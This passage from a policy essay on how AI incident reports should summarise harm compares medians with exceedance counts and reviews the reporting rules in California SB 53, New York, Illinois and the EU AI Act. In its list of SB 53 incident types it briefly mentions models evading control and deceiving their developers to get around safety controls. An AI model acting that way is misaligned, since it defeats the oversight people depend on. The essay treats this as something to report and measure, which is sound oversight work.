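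Counts at each severity level are more useful than a median. The MIT Risk Repository's *Harm Severity* page reports that the number of toxic and malicious content incidents rated "negligible" has fallen every year for seven years. A median would not reflect this decline until less than half of incidents were at the lowest level. The repository's *High Severity Multiple Categories* page reports that the number of incidents with moderate and high ratings in several categories has risen every year since 2012. Increased reporting may partly explain that rise. Dividing by the total number of incidents wouldn't fully correct for this, because the reporting of minor incidents may have grown at a different rate.

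A full set of counts by level works as an exceedance curve with only a few steps. Each type of harm needs its own curve, since Mylius doesn't treat a level 4 for privacy as equivalent to a level 4 for deaths.

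## Whether AI incident reports should publish them

Most public information about AI incidents comes from journalists, who often can't find out how much harm an incident did. New laws in three US states and the European Union require companies to report some incidents to governments. None of these laws requires anyone to publish a median, a tail measure or any other figure that shows how harm varies between incidents.

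### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The statute doesn't specify which statistics to include, so either a bare count or a full exceedance curve would comply.

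The office may not have the data for a curve, though. A company's report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The report has no field for deaths, injuries or financial losses, but a company can mention them in its statement.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain the same four items, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027.

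| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Field for the amount of harm | None | None | None | Estimated number of users affected (draft form) |
| First yearly summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | None required |

All three state summaries go to the governor and legislators. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the Illinois summary a "public report", but the statute doesn't use the word "public" for it.

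Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. They must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. National authorities must tell the European Commission about every serious incident, so the Commission could compile statistics for the whole EU. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to consolidate or publish the reports.

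Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Those rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. It is unclear what companies have to report under Article 73 before then.

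Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

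The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has checkboxes for the kind of harm, including one for death, but no field for how many people died or how much money victims lost. The only quantity on the form is an estimate of the number of users affected, which could differ greatly from the number of victims. For example, when a government uses an algorithm to accuse families of fraud, the users are civil servants, not the families accused.

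The European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance that it wants to align with the OECD's common reporting framework "wherever possible", but its draft form lacks the severity rating and the optional fields for deaths and economic losses that the OECD form includes. The OECD form describes one incident at a time, so it doesn't specify how to summarize many incidents.

### How a legal threshold affects the median

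SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, defines only one of the law's four types of critical safety incident.

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophe passes that threshold. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
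- A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody has to be hurt.

Most incidents in public databases, such as deepfake scams and suicides after chatbot use, would probably not qualify under any of these.

A reporting threshold excludes smaller incidents, so the median describes only the larger ones. Suppose property losses follow a power law with a slope of 1, so doubling the threshold halves the number of incidents above it. The median loss is then twice the threshold, or $2 billion under a law that covers losses above $1 billion and $200,000 under one that covers losses above $100,000. For a slope of α, the median is 2^(1/α) times the threshold. With SB 53's $1 billion threshold, the median would be about $1.6 billion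 at a slope of 1.5 and $2.4 billion at a slope of 0.8.

A median like this mainly reflects where legislators set the threshold. It would also be a poor warning of growing risk. If the number of billion-dollar losses tripled but the slope stayed the same, the median would still be $2 billion.

Exceedance counts don't have this problem if they start at or above the legal threshold. The number of losses above $10 billion would be the same under both laws, and it would triple if the number of billion-dollar losses tripled.

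Legislators could also choose lower thresholds. The EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, known as DORA, set thresholds of 100,000 clients or 10% of users affected, 24 hours in duration, two EU countries affected and €100,000 in losses, according to Gomez and colleagues. DORA also requires firms to combine incidents with the same root cause. SB 53 has no such rule, so 1,000 separate losses of $2 million from one faulty model might never reach the $1 billion threshold.

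Mixing the four types of incident makes a median even harder to interpret. Suppose that in one year, companies lose control of models three times, with one injury each time, and two catastrophes kill or injure 60 and 200 people. The median is one casualty. If the next year has the same two catastrophes but no loss-of-control incidents, the median rises to 130, even though there are three fewer casualties. The number of incidents with more than 50 casualties is two in both years.

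Deception incidents may have no casualties. Adding six such incidents to the first year would lower its median casualty count to zero, even though a model that deceives its developer may be the most important warning in the data. Any summary should list deception incidents in a separate row.

The EU's definition of a serious incident has no numerical threshold. It covers "serious harm" to health, for instance, and Gomez and colleagues note that developers have no measurable standard for what counts as serious. If companies interpret the word differently, or become more cautious over time, the median will change even if the amount of harm stays the same.

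The EU's AI Act records will also omit some of the worst cases. Article 73 limits reports about AI in medical devices to violations of fundamental rights, so a death caused by a faulty diagnostic system would be reported under the separate rules for medical devices. A tail measure based only on AI Act reports would exclude that death.

### The case for publishing more than a count

No one seems to have published an argument that AI incident reports should print medians and tail measures beside means, but some researchers have called for parts of this proposal. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI risk in government, industry, academia and civil society. They found a consistent need to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe, whereas an incident count measures only frequency.

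*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a standard record with 30 fields. One field is for severity, with four levels from "low", for brief slowdowns, to "critical", for nationwide outages. None of the fields is specifically for an amount. This is a missed opportunity, because the paper is mainly about telecoms and power networks, where operators could record how many users were cut off and for how long.

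The best reason for official reports to include tail measures is that nobody else will be able to calculate them. Anyone can use the ratings in MIT's tracker to make their own charts, but reports submitted under the three state laws are exempt from public records requests. If California publishes only a count of five incidents, outsiders won't be able to tell whether they were minor injuries or disasters.

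This is also a good time to choose a format, since no state has yet had to produce a summary. Changing the format later would make the early years hard to compare with later ones. Gomez and colleagues note that banks, too, had to agree on categories of loss before they could monitor their losses.

Other fields publish typical and extreme figures together. The Cyentia Institute's study of cyber losses reports both the median loss and the cost of an extreme one. Both figures grew, but readers need the two together to see that typical losses were catching up with extreme ones. EIA's indices of power outages with and without major events are useful for the same reason.

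Both precedents use a common unit, so they support publishing similar pairs for AI fraud, data breaches and service outages. For wrongful arrests or damage to democracy, counts at each severity level are probably the most anyone can publish.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to publishing tail measures is that there may be too few incidents to estimate them. SB 53 could easily produce fewer than ten reports a year. With five incidents, there is a 77% chance that none lies beyond the true 95th percentile, so a "95th percentile" calculated from them would probably be too low. It takes 59 incidents to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 5%.

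This is a good reason not to publish percentiles, but it doesn't apply to the raw data. An agency with five incidents could list all five with their casualties and approximate costs, which would give readers more information than any summary. Exceedance counts also work with small numbers, but a count of zero doesn't prove safety. A year with no incidents above a threshold is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to three a year.

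Small numbers also make it easier to identify companies and victims. California will anonymize its report, so the report won't reveal which AI models were involved (CalMatters, 2025). All three states also bar their agencies from including information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

A mean can reveal more than a tail measure does. If an agency reported two incidents with a mean loss of $3 billion, a company that had lost $2 billion in one of them could work out that the other had cost $4 billion. It couldn't work that out from a count of two incidents above $1 billion. If even the size of the largest event would identify someone, the agency could publish a range for it or combine several years. Secrecy matters less for large catastrophes, since the news media will almost certainly have covered any incident that killed more than 50 people,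 and a death toll is unlikely to be a trade secret.

Precise figures can look more accurate than they are. Mengesha and colleagues' count of 10,014 to 110,025 harmful chatbot conversations, for example, would be better rounded to "roughly 10,000 to 110,000". Their rule for expert estimates is sensible: they give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Their count of deepfake scam victims spans a factor of about 42,000, so a report that applied the same rule to database counts would list that figure as unknown.

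A company or agency could also choose thresholds that make its record look better. If its worst incident cost $900,000, it could publish the number of incidents above $1 million, which would be zero. A regulator could prevent this by setting several thresholds in advance, preferably at powers of ten, and keeping them from year to year. Dollar thresholds would occasionally need to be adjusted for inflation. With a slope of 1 and 3% annual inflation, the number of losses above a fixed threshold would grow by about a third in ten years even if nothing else changed.

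The risk that companies will use a low median to reassure people is harder to deal with, because the median may be accurate. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to report, so a cautious company may report doubtful cases as well as clear ones. That would improve the record but lower the median. The Commission's draft form lets a company conclude that an incident wasn't reportable after all, so anyone publishing an EU summary would have to state whether it included such cases.

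A report should therefore never publish a median on its own. If it has room for only one measure of severity, an exceedance count is the better choice. For many kinds of AI harm, a report would be better off with tail measures and no median, which means rejecting part of the original proposal.

Finally, collecting amounts costs money. This is a serious problem for the public databases, because news articles often don't include a figure and editors would have to investigate each incident themselves. But one more field is a small burden for companies that already have to file a report. The Commission's draft form already has fields for an AI system's serial number, lot number and firmware version, so it could surely include one for the number of people killed.

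Companies often won't know the full harm within 72 hours or 15 days. But all three state laws let them amend their reports, and the EU's draft form allows for initial, follow-up and final versions, so they could add the amount later. Companies may also worry that an estimate of the damage would help people sue them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a court might still use the estimate as evidence.

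### A possible reporting table

A report could have one table for each type of harm, so that nobody has to weigh deaths against financial losses. The example below uses the entries on chatbots and self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database.

| | Chatbots and self-harm, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Unit | Conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them |
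| Reporting threshold | None |
| Number of incidents | 12 |
| Incidents with unknown severity | 3 |
| Incidents above 1,000 conversations | 0 to 3 |
| Incidents above 1 million conversations | 0 to 3 |
| Largest incident | *Empty* |
| Exposure | About 12 million conversations in the US (estimate) |
| Mean | *Empty* |
| Median | *Empty* |

The three incidents with unknown severity are the ones that involve a pattern across many users, and there are only rough guesses of their size. One of them is almost certainly the largest incident, and none of the other nine incidents comes close to 1,000 conversations. Each exceedance count could therefore be anywhere from zero to three, depending on how many of the three passed the threshold.

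The mean has to be left blank because it depends on the three missing amounts. An editor could fill in the median, which depends only on the middle of the ranking and would be about one conversation. But this low figure would mostly reflect that journalists tend to write about one person at a time, and it could reassure people without good reason.

The exposure figure needs a warning against using it to calculate the rate of harm. Dividing 12 incidents by 12 million conversations would suggest a rate of one in a million, but the estimated share of harmful conversations is about a third.

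Deaths would be a better unit for the worst cases, but readers can't count them from the published breakdown because it puts suicide, self-harm and suicidal thoughts into a single group of six. A reviewer could probably count the deaths by reading the six entries.

A report on driverless cars would fill in more of the table. Waymo's mileage would be the exposure, and its published rates imply three exceedance counts: about 180 crashes with a reported injury, about 80 with an airbag deployment and about three with a serious injury or death. The mean and median would still be blank, because the rates don't include how many people were hurt in each crash.
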